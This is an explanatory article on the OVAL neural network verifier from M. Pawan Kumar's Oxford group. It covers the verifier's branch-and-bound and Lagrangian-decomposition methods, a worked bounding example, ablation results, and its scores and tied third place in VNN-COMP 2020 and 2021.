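# The OVAL neural network verifier of M. Pawan Kumar's group in the VNN-COMP competitions

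## What does a neural network verifier prove, and who built OVAL?

OVAL is a program that checks whether a neural network has a given property. It tries either to prove that the property holds or to find an input that violates it. M. Pawan Kumar's research group at the University of Oxford wrote it and entered it in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) in 2020 and 2021, the competition's first two years. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) report in *First three years of the international verification of neural networks competition (VNN-COMP)* that in 2021 OVAL competed for third place among twelve entrants with ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich and the University of Illinois.

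### The verification problem

OVAL handles networks built as chains of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and passes every sum through a simple non-linear function, usually the ReLU, $\max(0, x)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A verification problem consists of such a network, a set of allowed inputs, and a condition on the output. The verifier must either prove that every allowed input leads to an output that meets the condition or produce an allowed input whose output doesn't.

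The usual example is an image classifier. Suppose the network puts an image $x$ in class $t$, and let $\epsilon$ be a small number. The network is locally robust at $x$ if it also gives class $t$ to every image $x'$ whose pixels each differ from those of $x$ by at most $\epsilon$. In symbols,

$$\arg\max_i N(x')_i = t \quad \text{for all } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

where $N(x')_i$ is the network's score for class $i$. A counterexample is an "adversarial example", an image that may look the same to a person and yet gets a different label. Other properties have the same shape. Brix and colleagues give one for ACAS Xu, a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions: if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not rate a strong left or a strong right turn as the worst option.

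A proof of local robustness covers only one network, one image and one radius. It also usually applies to the network as an ideal mathematical function, whereas a real computer rounds its numbers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, point out that an input very close to the boundary between two classes can be classified differently depending on the details of the arithmetic.

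Within those limits, though, a proof covers every allowed input, which testing can't do. A small greyscale image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. Even if each pixel could take only two values, there would be about $10^{236}$ variants to try. An adversarial attack narrows the search, typically by following the network's gradients towards a wrong answer. If it finds one bad input, that refutes the property, but if it fails, a bad input may still exist somewhere it did not search. This has been a problem for several proposed defences against adversarial examples, which other researchers later broke. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020) gives that history as one motive for formal proofs.

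### Why exact answers are expensive

The question reduces to finding the sign of a minimum. For the classifier, the margin is the score of class $t$ minus the highest score among the other classes. If the smallest margin over all allowed images is positive, the network is robust at $x$. If it is negative, the image that attains it is a counterexample. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) shows how to do the same for any property built from linear inequalities with "and" and "or", by adding a few layers to the end of the network.

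Without the ReLUs, finding that minimum would be a linear program (minimising a linear function under linear constraints), which is routine to solve even at large sizes. But a ReLU whose input may be negative or positive is ambiguous, because it may be off, giving zero, or on, passing its input through. Fixing every ambiguous ReLU as on or off makes the problem a linear program again, but $k$ ambiguous ReLUs have up to $2^k$ such patterns, or about $10^{301}$ for $k = 1000$. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to solve it in time polynomial in the size of the network.

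Bunel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a toy network. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −2 and 2, and two ReLUs, one receiving $x_1 + x_2$ and the other $-x_1 - x_2$. The output $y$ is minus the sum of the two ReLU outputs, and the task is to prove that $y > -5$.

The property is true. Only one of the ReLUs can be on at a time, so $y = -|x_1 + x_2|$, which never falls below −4. A quick method that tracks only ranges gives a weaker bound. Each ReLU's input is between −4 and 4, so its output is between 0 and 4, and therefore $y \ge -8$. This is correct but too loose to prove the property, since −8 is below −5. The method doesn't account for the fact that the two ReLUs can't both be on, but splitting the problem into two cases does. If the first ReLU's input is at least zero, the second ReLU outputs zero and $y \ge -4$. The other case is symmetric, which completes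 the proof.

The range-tracking method is an incomplete verifier. It is fast and can prove some true properties, but it sometimes returns no answer. An attack, by contrast, can refute some false properties but can never prove a true one. Given enough time, a complete verifier always ends with a proof or a counterexample. In practice, if it reaches its time limit first, it also returns no answer.

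OVAL is a complete verifier that uses branch and bound. It computes a lower bound on the margin and, if the bound is not positive, splits the problem in two, either by dividing the set of inputs or by fixing one ReLU as on or off. It then computes a new bound for each part, discards any part whose bound is positive, and keeps splitting the rest. It stops when no part remains, which is a proof, or when it finds an input with a negative margin, which is a counterexample. In the worst case it still has to go through every on/off pattern of the ReLUs, so its speed depends on discarding large parts of the problem early. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) still describes branch and bound as the state of the art and names alpha-beta-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP in 2021, among the tools that use it.

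By 2020 there were many verifiers, and it was hard to tell which was best. Dozens of papers a year proposed new methods, often with new test problems that the methods could be tuned to. A group of researchers set up VNN-COMP that year so that teams could run their tools on shared problems, and it has taken place every year since. An instance consists of one network, one property and one time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. In their report on the seventh competition, held in Lisbon in July 2026, Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

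### The Oxford group and its papers

OVAL stands for Optimization for Vision and Learning, which was the group's name first and later the program's. According to the University of Oxford's *Optimization for Vision and Learning (OVAL)* page, the group is in the Department of Engineering Science and works on optimisation algorithms for computer vision and machine learning. Kumar was on the department's faculty from 2015 to 2021, after three years at École Centrale Paris.

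Kumar came to verification from computer vision. His dblp publication list, *M. Pawan Kumar*, includes papers from 2008 and 2009 on convex relaxations for labelling problems, which replace a hard discrete problem with an easier continuous one. In 2017 Kumar, Rudy Bunel, Alban Desmaison, Philip Torr and others published a linear-programming method for a labelling model common in image analysis. Verification needs much the same skills. Torr Vision, the site of Torr's research group, lists Kumar, Bunel, Desmaison and Pushmeet Kohli among its former doctoral students. The OVAL group's 2020 paper on Lagrangian decomposition has seven authors, five of whom are Torr and these four former students.

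The verification work began with the "unified view" paper, which Bunel, Ilker Turkaslan, Torr, Kohli and Kumar posted in November 2017 and published at the NeurIPS conference in 2018. The leading complete verifiers of the time, Reluplex (by Katz and colleagues) and Planet (by Rüdiger Ehlers), came out of automated reasoning and looked quite unlike optimisation software. Bunel and colleagues showed that both were forms of branch and bound, with a rule for choosing what to split and a way of bounding what remained. They could then replace these parts with better ones.

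They tested this on 188 properties of the aircraft network. Reluplex settled 79.26% of them within two hours each, while the best new method settled 98.40% within one hour and matched Reluplex's score in about a hundredth of the time. The new method was much slower per subproblem (1.81 seconds on average against 0.30, on a sample of 20 properties), but it was faster overall because its tighter bounds and better choice of splits left far fewer subproblems to examine. On a shallower network that predicts vehicle collisions, Planet and Reluplex were already extremely fast, which left little room for improvement.

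Jingyue Lu, of Oxford's Department of Statistics, joined for the longer journal version, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019), published in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in 2020. It lists Bunel and Lu as equal contributors. The main addition was BaBSR, a branch-and-bound method with a quick-to-compute rule for choosing which ReLU to split. The earlier paper's best method split the inputs instead, which works for an aircraft network with a handful of inputs but badly for images with thousands. The journal paper identifies the next obstacle as the linear program required for every subproblem, because the time to solve one could rise steeply with the size of the network.

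Two lines of work followed, one on choosing splits and one on computing bounds. For the first, Lu and Kumar trained a model to choose the split in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (ICLR 2020). This learned branching never became part of OVAL, and OVAL's code page lists it as separate work. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) give a likely reason in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*. Their own hand-written rule, Filtered Smart Branching, performed about as well without the heavy computation needed to train a model beforehand.

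The work on bounds went directly into the program. Bunel and Alessandro De Palma, again equal contributors, wrote the 2020 paper on Lagrangian decomposition with Desmaison, Torr and Kumar at Oxford and Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and Kohli at DeepMind. They used a dual method instead of a general-purpose solver. Every intermediate result of the dual method is a valid bound, so the program can stop it at any time. Bunel and colleagues could solve several hundred linear programs at once on a single GPU (the graphics processor on which most neural networks run). In 2021 De Palma, Harkirat Singh Behl, Bunel, Torr and Kumar published a dual solver for a tighter relaxation. Another paper that year, on improved branch and bound, combined the faster bounds with the new splitting rule. In it, De Palma and colleagues report average verification times up to 50 times shorter than those of earlier complete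 verifiers.

*The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) lists De Palma, Florian Jaeckle and Kumar, all of Oxford, as the team that entered OVAL in 2021. The team's description of the tool does not specify what each member contributed. Jaeckle's published work with Kumar that year was on learned methods, including a neural network that generates adversarial examples, which the code page also places outside the program. Bunel and Lu were not on the team, but OVAL is built on the branch-and-bound framework they developed with their co-authors. The first authors of these papers are Bunel, Lu and De Palma, while Kumar is always last author, customarily the senior researcher's position, so it would be wrong to treat OVAL as his own invention.

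### Why the group wanted proofs

Kumar has said little in public, under his name alone, about why the work matters. His clearest statement is the abstract of a talk he gave at a summer school in July 2023. It appears on the page for *Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) from STAI CDT, a British doctoral training centre for safe and trusted AI. In it, he gives two uses that justify the effort: "certification of robustness of neural networks, and applications in science."

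In a joint 2017 paper, Bunel and colleagues wrote that safety-critical fields had been slow to adopt deep networks mainly because nobody could predict the networks' behaviour, and that anyone who wants to use one in a self-driving car needs a way to verify it. They also described existing methods as still far from scaling to realistic networks. The 2020 paper on Lagrangian decomposition makes a more modest case for verification, which the methods of the time could better support. Proven bounds let researchers compare defences against adversarial examples rigorously, and keep them from overstating the strength of a defence just because no attack has broken it yet.

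Kumar's later work fits the talk's second use, science. The biography on the STAI CDT page lists him as a research scientist at DeepMind by July 2023, and in 2024 he and his co-authors published on certifying the errors of physics-informed neural networks, which approximate the solutions of differential equations. The references of *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) also list him as an author of the June 2025 paper on AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's coding agent for scientific discovery. That suggests he was still at the company in mid-2025, though an author list is weaker evidence than a biography, and his affiliation in late 2026 is unconfirmed.

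## How does OVAL search for a proof?

OVAL first rewrites every verification problem in a canonical form, as a network with a single output that must be at least zero for every allowed input. For robustness against one wrong class, that output is the score of the right class minus the score of the wrong one. For robustness against all the wrong classes, it is the smallest of these differences, which a few extra layers can compute because $\min(a, b) = a - \max(0, a - b)$.

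The program then applies branch and bound to this output, as it would to the margin. Each time it computes a lower bound, it also evaluates the real network at a promising input, because a negative output there is a counterexample.

### A worked example

A network with one input and two ReLUs is small enough to follow by hand:

$$f(x) = 0.6 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

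The output is 0.6 up to $x = 0$, falls to 0.1 at $x = 0.5$ and rises back to 0.6 at $x = 1$. The true minimum is 0.1, so the property holds and no attack can succeed. A network with thousands of inputs can't be graphed this way, so a verifier has to work with bounds.

The first ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 1 and the second's from −3 to 1, which makes both ambiguous. OVAL replaces each by a convex relaxation. If a ReLU has input $z$ between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, its output $y$ only has to satisfy

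$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

These inequalities describe a triangle with corners $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. The ReLU's graph is the two lower sides, and the relaxation adds the rest of the triangle. This relaxation comes from Ehlers's Planet verifier, and the triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph over that range. The relaxed problem allows every point the real one does, so its minimum is a lower bound on the real minimum.

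In the example, $f$ subtracts the first ReLU, so the worst case is the top of its triangle, $(x + 1)/2$. It adds the second ReLU, so the worst case there is the bottom, $\max(0, 2x - 1)$. The relaxed output is smallest at $x = 0.5$, where it equals $0.6 - 0.75 + 0 = -0.15$. This bound is too low for a proof, but $x = 0.5$ isn't a counterexample, because the real network outputs 0.1 there.

Splitting the first ReLU at $x = 0$ gives two cases. When the ReLU is off, its output is zero and the bound is 0.6. When it is on, its output is exactly $x$, and the bound is the minimum of $0.6 - x + \max(0, 2x - 1)$, which is 0.1. Both bounds are positive, so the proof is complete.

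The choice of which ReLU to split mattered. If the program had split the second ReLU instead, at $x = 0.5$, and kept the ranges it started with, the bound would have been −0.15 in both halves. The worst point lies on the boundary between the halves, and the first ReLU's triangle, which causes the error, would still be there.

### Bounds from Lagrangian decomposition

Minimising over all these triangles is a linear program. The group's earlier verifier, BaBSR, used Gurobi, a commercial general-purpose solver, to solve it, and this step slowed the verifier down. Bunel and colleagues instead split the problem up layer by layer.

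Let $\hat{x}_k$ be the list of inputs to the $k$-th layer of ReLUs. Two parts of the problem share it: the linear layer that produces these numbers and the ReLUs that receive them. Lagrangian decomposition gives each part its own copy, $\hat{x}_{A,k}$ and $\hat{x}_{B,k}$. It then drops the requirement that the copies be equal and charges a price $\rho_k$ for any difference:

$$q(\rho) = \min \; \hat{x}_{A,n} + \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \rho_k^{T}\left(\hat{x}_{B,k} - \hat{x}_{A,k}\right).$$

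Here $\hat{x}_{A,n}$ is the network's output, and the minimum is over all copies that satisfy the constraints of their own layer. Any $\rho$ gives a valid bound. When the copies agree, the sum is zero and the expression equals the relaxed output. The minimum also covers points where the copies disagree, so it can't be higher than the relaxed minimum. The program can therefore stop at any time and keep its current bound.

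Without the equality constraints, each layer has a solution that takes no search at all. At the input, the task is to minimise a linear function over a box, so each coordinate goes to its upper or lower limit according to the sign of its coefficient. For an ambiguous ReLU, a linear function over a triangle is smallest at a corner, so the program tries the three corners. A ReLU that is always on or always off leaves only a line segment, with two ends to compare. The prices then move in the direction of the remaining disagreement,

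$$\rho^{t+1} = \rho^t + \alpha^t\left(\hat{x}_B^* - \hat{x}_A^*\right),$$

where the stars mark the copies that attain the minimum and $\alpha^t$ is a step size. This is a supergradient step, the counterpart of a gradient step for a concave function with kinks.

The example has two Lagrange multipliers, one for $x$ and one for $2x - 1$. At $\rho = (0, 0)$ the bound is −0.4, the same as from tracking ranges alone. At $\rho = (0.4, -0.1)$ it is −0.3. There, the minimum on the input side is at $x = 1$, which makes the first copy $(1, 1)$, and the minimizing corners of the triangles make the second copy $(1, 0)$. A step of size 0.1 along the difference, $(0, -1)$, changes the multipliers to $(0.4, -0.2)$ and raises the bound to −0.2. The best multipliers, $(0.5, -0.25)$, give −0.15, which is the minimum of the linear program. No multipliers can give a higher bound with the same triangles.

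These steps suit a GPU because they are nearly the same as those used to run and train a network. Computing $\hat{x}_{A,k+1}$ from the chosen corners is a forward pass through a layer, and multiplying $\rho$ by the layer's weights is the same operation that backpropagation applies to gradients. OVAL can therefore use the fast routines in PyTorch, a standard deep-learning library, including those for convolutions. The group also wrote a "proximal" version, which adds a squared penalty on the difference between the copies. Each iteration takes more computation, but the program can calculate the best step size within it instead of using a preset schedule.

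*A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) had already presented a dual method with several of these advantages. It also solves each layer separately and can stop at any time with a valid bound. Its dual has two sets of variables, $\mu$ for the linear layers and $\lambda$ for the ReLUs. For ReLU networks, Theorem 2 of De Palma and colleagues shows that $q(\mu) \ge d(\mu, \lambda)$ for every $\mu$ and $\lambda$, where $q$ is their bound and $d$ is the older one.

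In the example, take $\mu = (0.5, -0.25)$. With $\lambda = (0, 0)$ the older dual gives −1.4, and it reaches −0.15 only with a suitable $\lambda$ such as $(1, -1)$. The decomposition gives −0.15 from $\mu$ alone. The two duals have the same best bound, so the theorem concerns the bounds reached before that point, which matter if the program stops early. It doesn't prove that the decomposition is faster, since each of its steps takes more computation. In the group's tests on images, though, the decomposition consistently gave tighter bounds than the older dual in the same time.

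### Choosing splits and spending time

Ideally, a program would bound both halves of the split for every ambiguous ReLU and choose the best split, but with thousands of ReLUs this takes far too long. The group's earlier rule, from BaBSR, instead gave every ReLU a rough score in a single backward pass.

Filtered Smart Branching (FSB) uses such scores only to shortlist splits. It takes the top ReLU in each layer under each of two scores, then computes actual bounds for both halves of every candidate split. It chooses the split whose worse half has the highest bound. It computes these trial bounds with CROWN and a similar method by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter. CROWN is a quick method that replaces each ReLU with one straight line above and one below, then carries the lines back to the input in one pass. De Palma and colleagues also changed the main score to favour splits that help both halves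 over splits that help only one.

OVAL processes subproblems in batches, starting with those that have the lowest bounds. In the group's experiments, a batch held 100 to 1,600 subproblems. OVAL splits every subproblem in the batch and bounds the resulting children together, initializing each child's dual variables with its parent's values.

OVAL also adjusts how many iterations it runs to compute each bound. Splits tend to raise the bound less as the search gets deeper, so at some depth a longer bound computation helps more than another split. OVAL keeps a running average of how much each split raises the bound, and it runs more iterations when they are expected to raise the bound more than a split would, after accounting for the extra time they take.

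### What each part contributed

De Palma and colleagues tested these choices on three networks that classify images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Each network had 100 properties to verify, with a limit of one hour per property. A timeout counted as one hour in the average. The properties come from earlier work by Lu and Kumar, who adjusted each radius so that the problem was neither too easy nor too hard for BaBSR. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above and shows the average time, with the share of timeouts in brackets.

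| Version | Base (3,172 ReLUs) | Wide (6,244 ReLUs) | Deep (6,756 ReLUs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR with Gurobi | 1,352 s (25%) | 1,237 s (17%) | 783 s (7%) |
| Proximal bounds on a GPU | 809 s (20%) | 499 s (10%) | 207 s (3%) |
| FSB | 527 s (11%) | 246 s (6%) | 31 s (0%) |
| CROWN for the ReLUs' input ranges | 385 s (7%) | 248 s (6%) | 18 s (0%) |
| Ranges computed once, at the start | 329 s (7%) | 230 s (6%) | 11.4 s (0%) |
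| Adaptive number of iterations | 309 s (7%) | 166 s (4%) | 10.5 s (0%) |

On the Wide network, the proximal version was more than twice as fast as Gurobi, although it went through about 30 times as many subproblems. Its bounds were looser but much faster to compute. However, the program timed out on 84% of the Wide properties when it used only CROWN and the Wong–Kolter method, which are also fast, for the final bounds.

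Gurobi ran on six CPU cores and the dual methods on a GPU, so comparing their times doesn't isolate the effect of the decomposition. A fairer comparison is with the older dual of Dvijotham and colleagues, which the group ran on the same GPU. The older dual averaged 639 seconds on the Wide network and 813 on the Base network, against 499 and 809 for the proximal method. Most of the gain over Gurobi therefore came from running a dual method on a GPU, and a smaller part from the new dual.

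FSB made the largest difference on the Deep network. In a separate comparison of splitting rules, which included an extra check on each subproblem, FSB cut the average time on that network from 234 seconds to 32, while the learned rule of Lu and Kumar averaged 88. On the other two networks, FSB beat the learned rule by only 10 to 14%.

The paper calls the full system BaDNB. The paper's headline speed-up of up to 50 times matches one comparison, on the Deep network, where BaDNB took 10.5 seconds and ERAN took 546. On the Base network, BaDNB was 2.6 times as fast as ERAN on average but timed out more often (7% against 5%).

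The group also tested BaDNB on two larger networks, with about 16,600 and 49,400 ReLUs, and compared it with ERAN, nnenum (a verifier by Stanley Bak and colleagues) and VeriNet (from Imperial College London). BaDNB's average runtimes were roughly two to five times lower, but the other tools' results came from the 2020 competition, where they ran on various CPUs with a limit of five minutes. BaDNB ran on a GPU with a limit of an hour, and the group counted every five-minute timeout as an hour.

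This greatly affects the averages. On the smaller of the two networks, VeriNet averaged 846 seconds over 82 properties, but 834 of those seconds come from its 19 timeouts. It solved the other 63 properties in about 15 seconds each. BaDNB has a real advantage in leaving only four unsolved, but these figures don't show how many of the 19 VeriNet would have solved with an hour.

### The 2021 entry

For VNN-COMP 2021 the team kept FSB but changed how the program computed bounds. Bak and colleagues list two bounding methods for that entry: Beta-CROWN, from the rival alpha-beta-CROWN team, and the group's own Active Set, for harder properties. The group's 2020 entry used the learned splitting rule, according to the paper *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), but the released program doesn't include that rule.

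Beta-CROWN corrects a weakness in CROWN, which can't make full use of a split. Suppose the program has fixed the second ReLU as on in the worked example. CROWN replaces that ReLU by $2x - 1$ but ignores the condition $2x - 1 \ge 0$. The lower bound becomes $1.5x - 0.9$, which falls to −2.4 at $x = -1$, an input the split has ruled out. Beta-CROWN subtracts $\beta(2x - 1)$ from this expression, with $\beta \ge 0$. The subtracted term is never negative where the condition holds, so the result is still a valid lower bound for any such $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.75$ the $x$ terms cancel and the bound is −0.15.

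The program improves all the $\beta$ values with a few gradient steps. Wang and colleagues prove that, if the ReLUs' input ranges stay fixed, the best settings reach the exact minimum of the linear program with its splits. Beta-CROWN thus aims at the same bound as Lagrangian decomposition, and its appeal for OVAL was speed. On the same three networks it averaged 118, 78 and 5.7 seconds, against BaDNB's 309, 166 and 10.5, although the BaDNB times were taken from the Oxford paper, not rerun on the same machine. The Beta-CROWN runs also used FSB, which came from the Oxford group. With BaBSR's older rule, Beta-CROWN's average on the Base network rose to 226 seconds.

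Active Set uses a tighter relaxation, by Ross Anderson and colleagues, which treats a ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. Take $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b)$ with $a$ and $b$ each between −1 and 1. At $a = 1$, $b = -1$, the true output is 0. The triangle depends only on the sum, which ranges from −2 to 2, and allows any output up to 1 at this point. The tighter relaxation also requires the output to be at most $a + 1$ and at most $b + 1$, and the second bound forces it to 0. The number of such constraints can grow exponentially with the number of inputs to the ReLU, so Active Set starts without them and adds a few at a time, choosing those that the current solution violates most.

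De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, tested Active Set on the same 300 properties. All of them were true, so the test did not measure how well it finds counterexamples. With BaBSR's splitting rule, replacing the group's own solver for the triangle relaxation with Active Set cut the average time on the Wide network from 534 seconds to 170 and timeouts from 12% to 3%. On the Deep network, the average fell only from 253 seconds to 227. Running Active Set for longer on each subproblem gave tighter bounds but often made proofs slower.

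OVAL therefore chooses between fast and tight bounding methods during the search. If a subproblem's bound is $-L$ and each split raises it by about $i$, the search needs roughly $L/i$ more levels, and the number of subproblems doubles at each level. A method whose bounds are higher by $g$ saves $g/i$ levels, which makes the remaining search about $2^{g/i}$ times smaller. OVAL switches to the tighter method when this factor is larger than the ratio of the tighter method's time per bound to the faster method's. With $g = 0.2$ and $i = 0.1$, for example, OVAL switches if the tighter method takes less than about four times as long per bound.

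The entry searched for counterexamples with MI-FGSM, an attack that repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that lowers the output and keeps momentum from earlier steps. The team adapted the attack from image classification to general properties. For networks with few inputs, OVAL could split the input ranges instead of the ReLUs.

The entry used no external solver, so it needed no Gurobi licence. It supported fully connected and convolutional layers, ReLUs, max-pooling and average pooling. The network also had to be a single chain of layers. OVAL's code page specifies alternating linear layers and ReLUs, with simple arithmetic and reshaping in between, and no connections that skip a layer.

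## How did OVAL do in 2020 and 2021, and why?

OVAL's only official rank is from 2021, when it tied for third place with ERAN. The organisers did not rank the tools in 2020, and OVAL's figures from that year are hard to find.

### The unranked competition of 2020

Changliu Liu and Taylor Johnson chaired the first competition. Johnson (2020), in *VNN-COMP 2020 Call for Participation*, described it as friendly and said it would have no rankings because the field was in its infancy. The main purpose was to get researchers to share test problems and agree on standard forms for them. Eighteen teams had planned to enter before the COVID-19 pandemic. Bak (2020), in *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, lists them, including "Branch-and-Bound (Oxford / DeepMind)". Eight teams took part, including the Oxford group.

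Only one team entered all five benchmarks. Each team ran its tool on its own computers. According to Brix and colleagues, these had 4 to 40 CPUs and 16 to 756 GB of memory, so the reported times cannot be compared fairly.

The organisers never published the 2020 report as a paper, and VNN-COMP's website lists it as available only on Overleaf. De Palma and colleagues reproduce some of its figures for rival tools but none for their own group's entry, which used the learned splitting rule. They did test something close to that entry. With the same rule and the proximal bounds, their program averaged 634 seconds on the Base network and 275 on Wide, while ERAN averaged 806 and 632 in the competition. But ERAN timed out less often on Base (5% against 14%), and it ran on 14 CPU cores while the Oxford program ran on a GPU.

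More teams tried the two larger CIFAR-10 networks on which the group later tested BaDNB. VeriNet solved 100 of the 138 properties, and ERAN and nnenum solved 92 each. VeriNet ran on an eight-core desktop processor and nnenum on a 40-core cloud machine. De Palma and colleagues call VeriNet and nnenum the competition's two best performers. This suggests that the group's own entry didn't beat them, although they may have meant only rival tools. SAIL (2020), the Imperial College group behind VeriNet, reported that its tools VeriNet and Venus were among the top performers on several benchmarks.

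It is also unclear from the published accounts what hardware OVAL used. Brix and colleagues write that all teams used only CPUs in 2020, but the group's paper on Lagrangian decomposition from that year describes code built for a GPU. Perhaps the organisers recorded only CPUs and memory, or the team ran the program without a GPU.

### The rules in 2021

For the second competition, the organisers ran every tool themselves on rented Amazon servers. Each team chose between a machine with 48 virtual CPUs and one with a V100 GPU but only 8 virtual CPUs. Each cost about three dollars an hour. OVAL, alpha-beta-CROWN and ERAN used the GPU machine, and VeriNet used the CPU machine.

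According to Bak and colleagues, a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, but only 1 for a counterexample if random tests or a simple attack could also find one. It lost 100 points for a wrong answer. The fastest tool on each instance earned 2 extra points and the second fastest earned 1. The organisers treated all times under a second as one second and counted times within 0.2 seconds of each other as equal, so several tools could earn the full bonus.

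For example, on one aircraft instance, nnenum proved the property in 6.4 seconds and earned 12 points, and Venus took 10.5 seconds and earned 11. VeriNet took 41.1 seconds, OVAL 62.5 and alpha-beta-CROWN 64.8, and each earned 10. The other tools that tried it timed out and earned nothing.

The organisers then scaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool got 100, and added up each tool's scaled scores. With eight scored benchmarks, the highest possible total was 800. The table gives the final scores of the top four tools, with the number of instances each solved in brackets.

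| Benchmark | alpha-beta-CROWN | VeriNet | ERAN | OVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acasxu | 90.7 (185) | 97.0 (185) | 78.8 (171) | 93.9 (185) |
| cifar10_resnet | 100 (58) | 88.0 (48) | 80.6 (43) | not entered |
| eran | 100 (61) | 87.8 (49) | 70.1 (47) | 36.9 (21) |
| marabou-cifar10 | 100 (53) | 86.9 (52) | 98.1 (52) | 97.8 (53) |
| mnistfc | 100 (70) | 92.7 (60) | 84.7 (56) | 87.6 (58) |
| nn4sys | 100 (75) | 81.9 (71) | 80.2 (71) | 67.1 (60) |
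| oval21 | 89.0 (14) | 88.4 (13) | 52.4 (8) | 100 (14) |
| verivital | 100 (60) | 82.4 (58) | 98.4 (58) | 98.6 (58) |
| Total | 779.7 (576) | 705.0 (536) | 643.4 (506) | 581.8 (449) |

### Where OVAL lost points

OVAL finished 198 points behind alpha-beta-CROWN, and 163 of those points came from two benchmarks, cifar10_resnet and eran.

The cifar10_resnet benchmark uses residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. OVAL accepted only networks with a single chain of layers, so it couldn't enter. The alpha-beta-CROWN team had proposed the benchmark to encourage developers to support more general networks, and only four tools entered it. If OVAL had matched the lowest of their scores, Marabou's 62.6, its total would have been 644.4, one point above ERAN's. Even the maximum score of 100 wouldn't have closed OVAL's 123-point gap to VeriNet.

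The eran benchmark has 36 images for a ReLU network and 36 for a network that uses the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function. OVAL didn't support sigmoids, so it couldn't solve half of the instances. It also solved only 21 of the 36 ReLU instances, while alpha-beta-CROWN must have solved at least 25 of them, since it solved 61 of the 72 instances overall.

A likely reason is that alpha-beta-CROWN also used Gurobi on this benchmark. Before starting its search, it used Gurobi to compute the tightest possible input ranges for as many neurons as time allowed. It did the same on mnistfc, another set of fairly small, fully connected networks, where it solved 70 instances to OVAL's 58. OVAL used no external solver. Bak and colleagues didn't test how much Gurobi contributed, but the alpha-beta-CROWN team reported that it helped on some benchmarks even with the GPU machine's weak CPUs.

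OVAL also did poorly on nn4sys, whose networks predict where a record sits in a database. These networks have one input and one output but a very large number of weights, most of them zero. OVAL solved 60 instances, while alpha-beta-CROWN solved 75, and OVAL was never the fastest. Bak and colleagues don't give a reason.

On the remaining benchmarks, OVAL was close to the best tools or ahead of them. It solved 185 of the 186 aircraft instances, and no tool solved more. On marabou-cifar10, where nearly every solved instance had a counterexample, it found 53 counterexamples, one more than the next-best tool.

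Without cifar10_resnet and eran, alpha-beta-CROWN has 579.7 points, OVAL 545.0, VeriNet 529.3 and ERAN 492.6. Without OVAL's own benchmark as well, OVAL is still narrowly second, with 445.0 to VeriNet's 440.9 and ERAN's 440.2. The benchmarks in these totals were chosen after the fact, and the two where OVAL did worst are left out. Dropping eran also removes OVAL's weak result on the ReLU half. OVAL's second place comes from speed, since VeriNet solved more instances on the six remaining benchmarks, 439 to OVAL's 428. The totals show that OVAL was competitive on networks it could read, but they aren't a fairer ranking than the official one.

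### Two first places

OVAL came first on oval21, which its own team proposed, and on cifar2020, which didn't count towards the total.

On oval21, OVAL and alpha-beta-CROWN each solved 14 of the 30 instances, proving 12 and finding counterexamples for two. OVAL won by 164 points to 146 because it was the fastest tool on 11 instances, while alpha-beta-CROWN was fastest on two. VeriNet solved 13 instances. More than half of the instances were not solved by any of the three tools.

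*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) reprints OVAL's average time on oval21 as 393 seconds, with 53.33% of instances (16 of 30) timing out. If each timeout counts as the full 720 seconds, OVAL averaged only about 20 seconds per solved instance. The paper lists 11 proofs instead of 12, but 16 timeouts are consistent with the official count of 14 solved instances.

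OVAL had some advantage here because the group chose the difficulty of the instances, and the networks were the same sizes as the ones it had used to develop its methods. But the Beta-CROWN researchers had also tested the method behind their tool on networks of those sizes.

The cifar2020 benchmark combined the two larger CIFAR-10 networks from 2020 with a new, bigger one. The organisers included it to measure the field's progress since the year before. OVAL solved 187 instances to alpha-beta-CROWN's 190, but won by 2,209 points to 1,996 because it was the fastest on 174 instances, compared with 43 for alpha-beta-CROWN.

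The three extra instances matter little, because the tools had left little of the benchmark to solve. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) reports that the two best tools solved 190 and 189 instances. OVAL's speed advantage is more informative, especially because Beta-CROWN, one of its two bounding methods, came from the team it beat. Even so, scoring cifar2020 would not have changed the final order, as OVAL would have had 681.8 points and ERAN 722.6.

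### The shared third place

In the final table, ERAN finished 62 points ahead of OVAL, but under the organisers' original calculation OVAL led by 582.0 to 581.1. Almost all of the difference comes from a few seconds of start-up time.

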